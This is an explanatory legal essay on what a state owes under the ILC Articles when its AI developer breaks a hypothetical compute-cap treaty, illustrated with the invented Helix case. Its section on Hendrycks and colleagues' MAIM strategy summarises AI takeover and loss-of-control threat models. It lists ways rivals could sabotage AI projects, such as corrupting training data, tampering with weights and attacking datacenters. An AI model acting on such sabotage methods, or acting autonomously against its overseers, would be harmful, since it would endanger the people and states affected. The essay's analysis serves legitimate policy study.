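# What a state owes when its AI developer breaks a treaty

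## The rules on state responsibility and a worked case

State responsibility is the part of international law about what follows when a state breaks an obligation it owes to other states. It covers the breach of any international obligation, so it applies to AI even though nobody drafted it with AI in mind. Early attempts to write it down dealt mostly with injuries to foreigners and their property. Suppose a state promises other states by treaty that it will not train AI models above a certain size, and a company acting on that state's orders trains one anyway. If the treaty doesn't set out what happens next, the law of state responsibility does.

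Lawyers therefore separate two kinds of rule. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do, such as a ban on large training runs. Secondary rules determine whether a state has committed a breach and what it owes if it has. *State responsibility*, the official guide to the drafting history from the UN's International Law Commission, dates this separation to 1969. The Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, decided then to work out the principles of responsibility and leave aside the rules that place obligations on states. The secondary rules apply unless negotiators write special rules of their own, so an AI treaty that doesn't mention consequences still gets a full set.

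### When a state has committed a wrongful act

The Commission completed its 59 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the ILC Articles) in 2001. They are reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of its international obligations.

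That definition requires neither damage nor bad intent. The primary rule may require either one (a treaty might forbid only training that causes harm, for example), but the general law does not. A state that breaks a flat ban on certain training runs commits a wrongful act on the day the run breaks the ban, even if the model never hurts anyone. Under Article 13, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it when the act occurs, so other states have no complaint under a treaty that the state had not yet joined at that time.

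A company's conduct is not ordinarily attributed to the state. The ILC Articles make exceptions, and four could apply to an AI developer. The developer may be an organ of the state, like a ministry or a public laboratory with that status in domestic law (Article 4). It may be exercising governmental authority that domestic law gives it (Article 5). It may in fact be acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in the conduct at issue (Article 8). Or the state may later acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own (Article 11). Share ownership is not one of these exceptions, so a government can own most of a developer without being responsible for everything the developer does. If a ministry orders the developer to do something, that conduct is attributed to the state because of the order, not the shareholding.

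The ILC Articles also recognise several excuses for a breach, including consent, self-defence and force majeure. A government caught exceeding an AI cap would probably plead necessity, arguing that a rival was about to build a dangerous model and it had to have one first. Article 25 makes this plea hard to win. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the situation. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state should compensate others for material loss.

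### What the ILC Articles are

The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The Commission began studying the subject in 1955 and finished the text in 2001 under James Crawford, the last of five special rapporteurs, the members who lead the drafting on a topic. A 1996 draft included a part on settling disputes, but the 2001 text does not. A state with a sound claim under the ILC Articles can therefore take it to a court only if both sides have accepted that court's jurisdiction some other way.

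In December 2001 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 56/83, which took note of the ILC Articles, annexed them and commended them to governments, but left open whether they should become a convention. The Assembly has returned to that question every few years since without settling it. Its legal committee, the Sixth Committee, most recently discussed it in October and November 2025 and summarized the discussion in *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*.

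Delegations that wanted a convention argued that it would bring legal certainty and let every state take part in settling the rules on an equal footing. Several also wanted it to add machinery for settling disputes, which the 2001 text lacks, as a guard against abuse. Delegations opposed to a convention worried that reopening the text might lead states to dispute provisions that courts now apply with little controversy. Some suggested a compromise in which the Assembly would adopt the ILC Articles as a declaration, without any negotiation. Thornton (2025), speaking for the United States in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, credited the articles with giving useful guidance over two decades and noted that states remain divided on a convention. Greg Reisman, who delivered the United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), ranked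 the articles among the Commission's most important achievements.

The Committee adopted its resolution without a vote, and the Assembly followed in December 2025 with resolution 80/159. The next debate is in 2028, when a working group is again supposed to examine the question "with a view to taking a decision", a phrase the Assembly has used since 2013.

In the meantime, the ILC Articles get their force from customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. These rules bind states without any signature. In the 2025 debate, some delegations described the articles as largely reflecting custom, and the General Assembly has acknowledged that a growing number of decisions by courts and tribunals refer to them. But the UN Sixth Committee summary also records that some delegations said courts have cited certain provisions rarely or not at all, and that one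 proposal was to use the working group for the articles that do not yet have consensus. The basic rules (the two elements of a wrongful act, the duty to stop, and the duty to repair) are about as secure as customary rules get, but the rules on what states may do to enforce them are more contested, especially when the enforcing state was not itself injured.

### What a breach sets off

Once a state has committed an internationally wrongful act, it is the "responsible state", and new duties fall on it at once. No court has to rule first and no other state has to complain. Article 28 ties the consequences to the wrongful act itself, and the next five articles set out the general principles:

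- Article 29: the responsible state must go on obeying the rule it broke.
- Article 30: it must stop the wrongful act if the act is still going on (cessation) and, where the circumstances call for it, offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition.
- Article 31: it must make full reparation for the injury it caused, whether by restoring what was there before, by paying or by acknowledging the wrong.
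- Article 32: it may not rely on its domestic law to justify a failure to do any of this.
- Article 33: it may owe these duties to one state, to several or to the international community as a whole, depending on the obligation and the circumstances of the breach.

The continuing duty in Article 29 matters for an AI cap because a government that has just broken the cap may be tempted to treat it as dead, or to treat compensation as the price of a licence. Under Article 29, the cap applies to the next training run exactly as it applied to the last one, even if the state pays compensation. The other parties may be able to suspend or end the treaty if the breach is serious enough, but that option comes from the separate law of treaties, and only they can use it.

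Under Article 32, domestic obstacles do not reduce what a responsible state owes under international law. This matters because much of what the state would have to do about an AI developer depends on domestic law. A trade-secrets statute may stop officials from showing the model to inspectors, a constitution may protect a company's property from seizure, or parliament may refuse to vote the money for compensation. Article 3 applies the same principle to the breach itself. International law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful, even if a domestic statute permitted it.

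The duties in this part of the ILC Articles apply only to states, so a developer owes nothing under them, and they give a company that has lost money no claim of its own. Article 33 preserves any right that people or companies may have directly from another source, such as a human rights or investment treaty. A robbed bank might also sue the developer in a national court, but that would be an ordinary private lawsuit, which the court could decide without considering state responsibility.

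### Where AI diplomacy stands

The rules on state responsibility apply only when a state breaches a primary rule. For AI training, the obvious primary rule would be a treaty cap, but as of early December 2026 no treaty in force sets one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026, but its purpose is to establish an intergovernmental body.

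The most prominent recent push came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop it within a year. A framework need not be a treaty. The next day, Guterres asked the Security Council for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he spoke of common baselines and of working toward a framework. The weapons talks are a bad sign for both efforts, since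 they have just ended in an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

On 9 November, two weeks before the Barbados summit, the French presidency released its own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unusually, both governments and AI companies signed it. Counts of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the Dutch government, lists nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six states and ten companies. By the Barbados summit, President Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch.

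One passage in the Paris Call comes close to addressing state responsibility. The policy makers who signed it "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, but recognising a need does not amount to accepting an obligation. A government that signed and then did nothing would face embarrassment, but it would be hard to identify any international obligation it had breached, and Article 2 does not apply without one. The companies' promises, such as the one to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, are even further from establishing state responsibility, because a private company's promise is not an obligation of any state.

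Other efforts are similar. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). If a rule is ever adopted, the channel could make a breach easier to discuss quickly.

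Much of the talk about accountability has also been about companies. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said yes when asked whether a frontier AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, allAfrica reported. Her answer leaves open what happens when a government is behind the lab.

### The worked case

States A, B and C are parties to an invented treaty. It bans training runs that use more than a fixed amount of computing power (the compute cap) unless inspectors have examined them. It also bans publishing the weights of any model trained in violation of that rule. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

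Helix is an AI developer in State A, which owns a majority of its shares. A ministry of State A instructs Helix to train a model above the cap without inspection. Helix does so, deploys the model, and then publishes the weights. The ministry's instruction covers the whole programme, including publication, so Article 8 attributes all of it to State A. If the ministry had ordered only the training run, the publication would need its own link to State A, because Article 8 covers only conduct that the state instructed, directed or controlled. State A has no excuse such as necessity.

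Criminals with no connection to State A download the weights and use the model against banks in State B. The banks lose $400 million. They would have lost $150 million of that anyway, to attacks the criminals could have carried out with older tools, so the published weights account for the other $250 million. State C loses nothing in the attacks. It has kept to the cap throughout, although this has held back its own AI industry somewhat, and has now learned that State A broke it.

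The case is designed to raise three difficulties. Criminals took the money, which gives State A an argument against State B's claim for compensation. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them, so State A may be unable to comply fully with an order to restore the earlier situation. The treaty also bans training and publication but has no clause on deployment, so whether State A must switch the model off depends on how the ban on training is interpreted. State A will presumably interpret it narrowly.

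In the variant, the ministry gave no instruction. Helix decided by itself to exceed the cap, and the ministry ignored two warnings from inspectors. Everything afterwards happens as before, including the $400 million. Helix's conduct is no longer attributable to State A, despite State A's majority shareholding. But the ministry is an organ of State A under Article 4, and Article 2 covers omissions as well as actions. If State A had a duty to take reasonable care that developers on its territory respected the cap, the ministry's inaction may have breached it. State A's wrong would then be its own failure to act. The relevant evidence would be what officials knew after each warning and what they could still have done about it, rather than an order to Helix.

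## Four views of how a state should answer for its developer

Under the ILC Articles it matters a great deal whether State A's ministry ordered Helix's training run or only ignored the warnings about it. Some people who worry about dangerous AI think it should matter much less, and others doubt that the law of responsibility will have much to do with the outcome. There are roughly four positions:

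- The general law of state responsibility already covers AI.
- States have a duty to regulate AI, and should answer for failing in it whether or not they gave any orders.
- A treaty should give an international agency the power to stop a training run.
- Rival states will sabotage a threatening project without waiting for any of this.

### The general law is enough

The ILC Articles apply in the same way whatever technology is involved. Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's "origin or character". A limit on computing power is therefore no different from a limit on fishing. Once Helix's conduct counts as State A's, all the ordinary consequences of a breach follow.

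International law has usually absorbed new technology in this way. An analysis on Just Security, an online forum for national security and international law, cites the International Court of Justice's holding that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to every kind of weapon, whatever its technology. According to the analysis, some rules concern a single technology, such as radio broadcasting, but most are general enough to cover new ones by interpretation. The analysis is about primary rules, but its argument should apply at least as strongly to the secondary rules, which are more general still.

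The serious objection is that when an AI model autonomously does something nobody ordered or foresaw, there may seem to be no human conduct to attribute to the state. The usual reply is that earlier human choices can be attributed instead. An air-defence system in automatic mode selects and fires at incoming missiles, leaving its operator almost no time to intervene. But a commander chose to switch it on, and somebody chose to buy it before that. Those choices are the conduct of state organs. The general law doesn't require bad intent, so the state can't excuse itself by saying that no official wanted the result.

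The objection barely applies to the worked case, because people at Helix did the training and publishing on a ministry's orders. It would matter more if the model had robbed the banks without being told to.

Those who rely on the general law can add that it applies early. States B and C could object as soon as the run breaks the ban, before Helix publishes anything, and State B could later claim its $250 million. In the variant, the two states would object to the ministry's inaction.

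The general law has no monitoring or enforcement machinery of its own, so States B and C have to discover the breach, complain about it and find some way to make State A respond. They also need a primary rule that State A has broken, and the cap exists only in the invented treaty.

### A duty to regulate

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from that missing rule and ask what international law already requires states to do about the possibility that AI wipes out humanity. They find that existing regulation mostly deals with narrower problems such as privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems outright, but neither it nor the Council of Europe's convention directly addresses the risk of extinction. Druzin and colleagues nevertheless conclude, in three steps, that states have an obligation to regulate.

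Druzin and colleagues argue that a government breaches its own obligations if it leaves the development of AI that might cause human extinction unregulated, whoever owns the developer. They claim only that experts generally put the probability of extinction above zero and cannot say how far above. Under the precautionary principle in environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive measures where an activity might do serious and irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that this has become a general principle of international law and now extends to any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and also requires them to protect people's lives against threats from others. On their reading, the duty to protect life therefore covers a threat whose probability nobody can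 yet state.

A good practical reason for a duty to regulate is that attribution alone gives states an incentive to keep their distance from developers. The less a ministry directs a developer, the less of the developer's conduct counts as the state's, so a government that wants a powerful model without the legal risk has reason to encourage Helix in general terms and put nothing in writing. A duty to regulate removes most of that incentive. In the variant, State A would have to explain why it did nothing after two warnings, and it couldn't answer that Helix acted alone. The duty would bind State A even if it had never joined the treaty.

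Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat tech company leaders' own warnings about AI as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Wanting such efforts does not commit them to the view of Druzin and colleagues that international law already obliges states to regulate.

That claim depends heavily on the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle means in law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not find that it already was. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or under its control, so although Druzin and colleagues describe the threat from AI as transnational, people in State B would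 still have to show that State A owed them the duty.

The argument also fits the worked case less well than it first appears, because it is about protecting lives and State B's banks lost money. State B could say that State A should have regulated Helix, but it would struggle to justify a $250 million claim by citing a duty to prevent extinction. A treaty clause requiring each party to keep its developers under the cap would help State B much more, because State B wouldn't have to argue about extinction. Either way, State A would be answering for poor supervision, and how much care supervision requires is a question of due diligence.

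### An agency that can stop the run

Both approaches hold State A to account after something has gone wrong. For people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, this is too late, because nobody would be left to pay or receive reparation. This view underlies *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published online as a companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

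The criticism of the ILC Articles is implicit in the proposal's design. The drafters don't present their text as a criticism, and they acknowledge that they are not well-versed in international law. They propose a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, which could order a pause in a training run if monitoring turned up worrying capabilities. Its director-general could change the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last thirty days unless the agency's council approved it for longer.

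International courts can take decades to decide compensation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda before the International Court of Justice in 1999 over its military intervention, and the Court set the compensation in 2022. The Court can issue emergency orders within weeks, but only where it appears to have jurisdiction.

Two features of the draft would change the argument over Helix. Each party promises neither to conduct training runs above the limits nor to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. On a natural reading, State A breaks that promise whether the ministry ordered the run or just let it happen, so attribution matters much less. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so State A couldn't defend itself by saying that Helix only wanted a better coding assistant.

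If the agency worked as intended, its staff would find the run in progress and halt it before there were any weights to publish. State B's banks would lose $150 million instead of $400 million. Preventing the extra loss is better than winning compensation for it later, and this is the best argument for having an agency.

But in the main version of the case, a ministry ordered the run knowing that the treaty banned it. An order from the agency would be another international obligation, which State A might also ignore. The other parties would then again have to work out what they may do to a state that doesn't comply. The draft provides for a dispute process and for "Protective Actions" by the parties, so its drafters evidently don't expect orders alone to be enough.

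Governments would also have to create the agency. The drafters note that the International Atomic Energy Agency was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties. No equivalent agency exists for AI. Governments that have so far preferred declarations to binding rules would have to accept the rules and the agency together, and the drafters expect that this would take several treaties in practice.

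### Rivals who will not wait

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect powerful states to act whether or not anyone sets up an agency. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They begin by observing that no central authority protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own survival.

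Suppose one state is getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state loses control of the AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain enough military power to dictate to the rest. A government that expects to lose in both cases has a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that stopping a project is much easier than protecting one. Spies can learn what a developer is doing. Insiders or hackers can then corrupt the training data, tamper with the weights or make chips fail more often. Training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, so the developer may blame a poor result on bad luck. If covert methods fail, a rival can openly attack a datacenter's cooling or power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the datacenter, though Hendrycks and colleagues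 think bombing is probably unnecessary. A state could bury its datacenters, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project.

A state that understands all this should expect rivals to disable any bid for dominance, and so has less reason to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. They believe it is already the default situation between AI superpowers and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone.

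On this view, it hardly matters whether a state ordered a training run or failed to prevent it, because a rival that feels threatened will respond whether or not Article 8 is satisfied. Hendrycks and colleagues also dismiss a treaty to halt AI development. They think it would be toothless without verification, and they expect states to break it unless threatened with force. These are mainly predictions about how states will behave, and the law on countermeasures and the use of force may well forbid much of that behavior.

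They still see a use for agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which helped to keep both sides vulnerable and therefore cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings about AI, including clear steps of escalation and datacenters far from cities. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Like the superintelligence treaty's drafters, they want inspectors in datacenters, and the two groups differ mostly on what would make a government admit the inspectors.

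The weak point is knowing when to act. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that chips, computing power and datacenters are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms can produce a sudden jump. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories. Spying could itself raise tensions, because secrets that show how far a rival has got also help a country catch up.

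A government might miss the breakthrough that matters, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. In the second case, the government would have to answer to a state that had broken no rule.

MAIM would have done little for States B and C. They would have needed to discover the run while Helix was still training, and State C learned of it only afterwards. Destroying Helix's datacenter would not remove the copies of the weights that strangers had already made. Hendrycks and colleagues address that problem separately, by calling for much tighter security around the weights of dangerous models. Probably no one would have attacked Helix anyway, since MAIM is a theory about superpowers stopping a bid for dominance. A model that is good at robbing banks could do a lot of damage without looking like a bid for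 dominance, and States B and C may not have the means to sabotage anything.

### Whether the law of responsibility still works

Some academics also have doubts about the law. In spring 2026 a group met at the University of Bristol to discuss whether the law of state responsibility can still hold states to account, and the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, published their contributions in November. In *State Responsibility in Crisis*, Allinson (2026) writes that this law "was built for a world that no longer exists". It grew out of disputes in which one state injured another and it was fairly clear who had done what. Allinson's list of today's problems includes coalitions, private contractors, cyber operations, climate change and AI-supported systems. Under the existing rules, it is hard to separate the states that act from those that assist or merely make the act possible.

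In her keynote at the workshop, Violeta Moreno-Lax described three connected crises, concerning actors, conduct and harm. The Helix case can illustrate each. The actor, Helix, is a company that a state mostly owns but does not always direct. In the variant, the state's conduct is an omission, and it is hard to say on which day the ministry's silence became a breach. The harm reached State B through criminals whom State A had never heard of.

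Friškovec (2026), in *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, reports that the contributors disagreed about how bad the situation is, with some fairly optimistic and others sceptical. Some blamed vague primary rules, some the unclear role of causation, and some the law's failure to deal with non-state actors. Antal Berkes gave one of the more hopeful examples, an EU regulation that bans products made with forced labour from the EU market. Under Article 41, states must not recognise or assist situations that arise from the most serious breaches of international law, but this duty is hard to apply to something like forced labour, which creates no illegal border or occupied territory. The regulation arguably turns the vague duty into something officials can enforce. Governments could do the same for a duty to restrain AI developers by writing licensing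 and inspection rules into their own statutes.

In the worked case, the doubts are strongest about compensation and negligence. If State A ordered the run, the breach is a conventional one, in which a known ministry gave an instruction and a known company carried it out. State B can ask State A to stop without first proving what caused its losses. Causation becomes a problem when State B asks for $250 million, and the variant adds the question of what the ministry should have done. Allinson's description of the law as made for two-state disputes also slightly understates the scope of the ILC Articles, since Article 33 already allows for duties owed to many states at once.

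### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how fast AI will advance and how well states can watch one another. The rest comes down to six questions about the law:

- **What can State A undo?** The copied weights are out of its reach, so under the general law the argument moves to money and promises. The treaty drafters and the MAIM strategists would both rather stop the run before there is anything to undo.
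- **What loss counts?** State B can show stolen money, although criminals stole it. State C has only the cost of keeping a bargain that State A broke. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a shift in the balance of power, and it is hard to see how a court would put a figure on that.
- **Who may complain?** State B has an obvious grievance. State C has to explain why a breach that cost it nothing in the attacks is its business. With an agency in place this might matter less, because the agency could take up the breach itself.
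- **Who may retaliate?** MAIM predicts that any state with the means will act if it feels threatened enough. The law is more particular about who may respond, against whom and how harshly.
- **What does negligence cost?** For Druzin and colleagues, failing to regulate is the central wrong. It doesn't follow that a careless state owes as much as one that gave the order.
- **Should a treaty replace the general rules?** An agency could act faster than a court, but a treaty that made its own procedures the only remedy might leave State B's banks with nothing. The negotiators could instead keep the ordinary remedies in place, so that State B could still claim its losses after the agency had dealt with Helix.

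## Stopping the breach and guaranteeing it will not recur

States B and C will want State A to stop the breach before anyone assesses losses. Article 30(a) of the ILC Articles obliges a responsible state to cease its wrongful act "if it is continuing". It can be hard to tell whether a breach involving an AI model is continuing. Helix's training run ends on a particular day, but afterwards the model serves customers, its weights remain on a server, and copies spread across the internet.

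### Completed and continuing breaches

Article 14 sorts breaches by how long they last. Under Article 14(1), an act without a continuing character is a breach at the moment the state performs it, "even if its effects continue". Under Article 14(2), a continuing act is a breach for as long as it goes on and conflicts with the obligation. (Duties to prevent an event have their own rule, in Article 14(3).)

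According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a breach continues only while "the wrongful act as such" continues. A state is therefore in continuing breach while it stations troops in another country without consent, detains a foreign official unlawfully, or keeps in force a law that a treaty forbids. If a state tortures someone, the breach stops continuing when the torture stops, even if the victim is still in pain.

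Taking property can be a completed breach or a continuing one. If a state expropriates a factory by legal process and ownership passes, the breach is complete that day, and the owner's later losses are its effects. If soldiers occupy land and keep the owner out without any transfer of ownership, the breach may well last as long as the occupation. The European Court of Human Rights relied on this distinction in a case about land that Greece had seized, without formally expropriating it, some eight years before accepting individual claims. The court could still hear the claim because the seizure was continuing.

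The same point could decide an AI dispute. Suppose Helix had published the weights a year before State A joined the treaty. If publication is a completed act, States B and C have no complaint about it. If it is a continuing act, State A has been in breach since it joined.

### The two conditions from Rainbow Warrior

In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, and New Zealand caught and imprisoned two of them. After a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, France agreed in 1986 to apologise, pay $7 million and keep the two agents on the Pacific island of Hao for at least three years. But France flew one agent, Major Mafart, to Paris for medical treatment in December 1987, and the other, Captain Prieur, who was pregnant, in May 1988. Neither went back, so New Zealand asked an arbitral tribunal to order France to return them to Hao for the rest of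 their three years.

Jiménez de Aréchaga, Bredin and Keith (1990), the arbitrators in *Case concerning Rainbow Warrior Affair*, found that France's failure to return the agents was a continuing breach, but they refused to order France to return them. A tribunal can order a state to stop only if the wrongful act is continuing and the obligation is still in force when the tribunal gives the order. New Zealand argued that the agents' time off the island shouldn't count towards their three years there. But a majority held that the obligation had expired on 22 July 1989, nine months before the award, so France was free to keep the agents in Paris when the tribunal ruled.

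France was still responsible for what it had done before that date. New Zealand got a public declaration of the breaches, and the arbitrators recommended that France put $2 million into a fund to promote friendship between the two countries.

France had in effect waited out its obligation, and a compute cap with an expiry date would let State A do the same. If the cap lasts five years and State A breaks it in the fourth, the cap could easily expire before a court case ends. To avoid this, negotiators could state in the treaty that time spent in breach doesn't count towards the five years. New Zealand argued the same about France's obligation, but their agreement had no clear words to support it.

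### Why cost is no excuse

Cessation can look just like restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. A state that frees a hostage arguably does both. But a state can refuse restitution if the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit, whereas the International Law Commission states that cessation has no proportionality limit.

A state can demand cessation even when stopping the breach would be expensive. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the demand only holds the other side to what it promised when it signed the treaty. If expense were a defence, a government could escape a treaty by investing so much in the breach that stopping would be ruinous. That is a realistic worry with AI, where a government might let a whole industry come to depend on a forbidden model and then argue that stopping would be too disruptive.

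State A could still argue that stopping is impossible. In *Case concerning Rainbow Warrior Affair*, the arbitrators took force majeure to require absolute and material impossibility, so difficulty or expense is not enough. They were more receptive to distress, which excuses someone who breaks a rule to save lives in their care. A majority accepted that a medical emergency justified flying Mafart out without New Zealand's consent, but France had to send him back once the emergency was over. If hospitals in State A relied on Helix's model, similar reasoning might allow the government to keep it running for them until they could safely switch to something else.

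State A probably couldn't pay to be released from the cap either. It owes compliance to State C as well as State B, so State B can't release it on everyone's behalf in exchange for $250 million.

### What State A would have to stop

The duty of cessation is easiest to apply to an unfinished training run. Once the run passes the cap without inspection, the breach is continuing and State A must have Helix halt the run. State A could also pause the run and call in the inspectors, since the treaty allows large runs that they have examined. Before the run reaches the cap, there is probably no breach to stop, even if other states expect one, unless the treaty also bans preparations. State A also can't halt one run and quietly begin another, because the Commission's commentary extends cessation to a series of separate breaches that looks likely to continue.

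The deployed model is a harder case because the treaty has no clause on deployment. State A will argue that it broke a ban on training, that the training is over, and that the model's present use is only an effect of the breach. The text gives this argument some support, because the negotiators also banned publication, so they had evidently thought about what happens after a run, and they left deployment out. States B and C would reply that a treaty should be read in light of its purpose, and that a cap achieves little if a state may keep using what it was forbidden to make. State A probably has the stronger argument. But if Helix keeps training the model after release, for example on its conversations with users, the extra computing power arguably counts as part of the same run, which would mean the breach hasn't ended.

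If State A does have to switch the model off, it will find it hard to claim that it can't. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 10:36 that evening, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) had reported that the company had withdrawn both. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled the models for all its customers.

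The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models, though it had no treaty breach to stop. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" over vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic objected that the directive didn't specify the security concerns and that the power to block unsafe deployments should be part of a transparent statutory process, but it complied within hours. State A owns most of Helix and was already giving it instructions, so State A should be able to act as quickly.

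The American order shows less about the weights. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, which it could do only because it still had the models. Anthropic had not published the weights, so nobody outside the company could keep running a copy.

Suppose Helix switches its model off but keeps the weights on a server. Whether deleting them counts as cessation or restitution depends on what the treaty forbids. New Zealand described the return of the agents as restitution, but the arbitrators treated it as cessation because France would only have been doing what the agreement already required. If an AI treaty bans keeping the weights of an illegally trained model, every day of storage is a breach and deletion is cessation. The treaty that binds State A bans only training and publication, so keeping the weights is not a breach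 and deletion would have to be restitution. State A could then argue that destroying a valuable model is out of proportion to the benefit. That argument is unusually strong here because strangers already have copies, so deleting Helix's own would achieve little.

Restitution could also help State B if the cap lapsed during the dispute. A tribunal can't order a state to cease breaching an obligation that has expired, but the arbitrators suggested that it might still be able to order the return of an object. State B might therefore do better to ask for deletion as restitution, though deleting a file isn't quite the same as returning an object.

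### Publication: one act or a continuing breach?

On one reading, the treaty forbids the act of publishing, which was complete when Helix posted the weights. Everything since, including the attacks on the banks, is an effect of that act. Publication then resembles an expropriation by legal process, which is a completed act even if its effects last. State A has to pay for the consequences, but there is no continuing breach for it to stop.

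On the other reading, Helix is publishing the weights for as long as people can download them. States B and C could point to forced disappearance, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treats as continuing until someone accounts for the missing person. The comparison is imperfect because a government can end a disappearance by revealing what it knows, but State A can't make strangers delete their copies. If the breach lasted until the last copy was gone, State A might never be able to end it.

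It seems more sensible to treat Helix's own download page separately from the copies elsewhere. While the page is up, Helix is still offering the weights to anyone. State A can end that, and must do so even if it makes little difference. Once the page is down, the remaining copies are better seen as effects of a completed act. A court could reach a different result, because "publish" can mean either releasing the weights or keeping them available.

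Negotiators could settle most of this in a few lines:

- **Stored weights.** A ban on "retaining" the weights of an illegally trained model would make storage a continuing breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for chemical weapons by forbidding states to "stockpile or retain" them.
- **Deployment.** The parties could promise not to operate such a model or allow anyone in their territory to operate it.
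- **Publication.** A ban on "making available or leaving available" would cover the download page for as long as it stays up. If the parties preferred the narrow reading, they could define the breach as the first release.
- **Copies elsewhere.** The parties could promise to take all feasible steps to have copies removed. State A could then breach the treaty by not trying, but not simply because strangers refused to cooperate.

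### Guarantees that it won't happen again

State A might do everything cessation requires and then order another run next year. Article 30(b) therefore obliges a responsible state to offer "appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, if circumstances so require". An assurance is usually a verbal promise, while a guarantee involves something more, such as preventive measures. As with cessation, this duty applies only if the underlying obligation is still in force.

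The International Law Commission calls guarantees against repetition rather exceptional. It kept the wording flexible because states had sometimes made abusive or excessive demands. Such guarantees make most sense when an injured state has reason to think that restoring the previous situation won't protect it. For example, after repeated demonstrations against the US embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, President Johnson insisted that regrets and compensation were no substitute for adequate protection.

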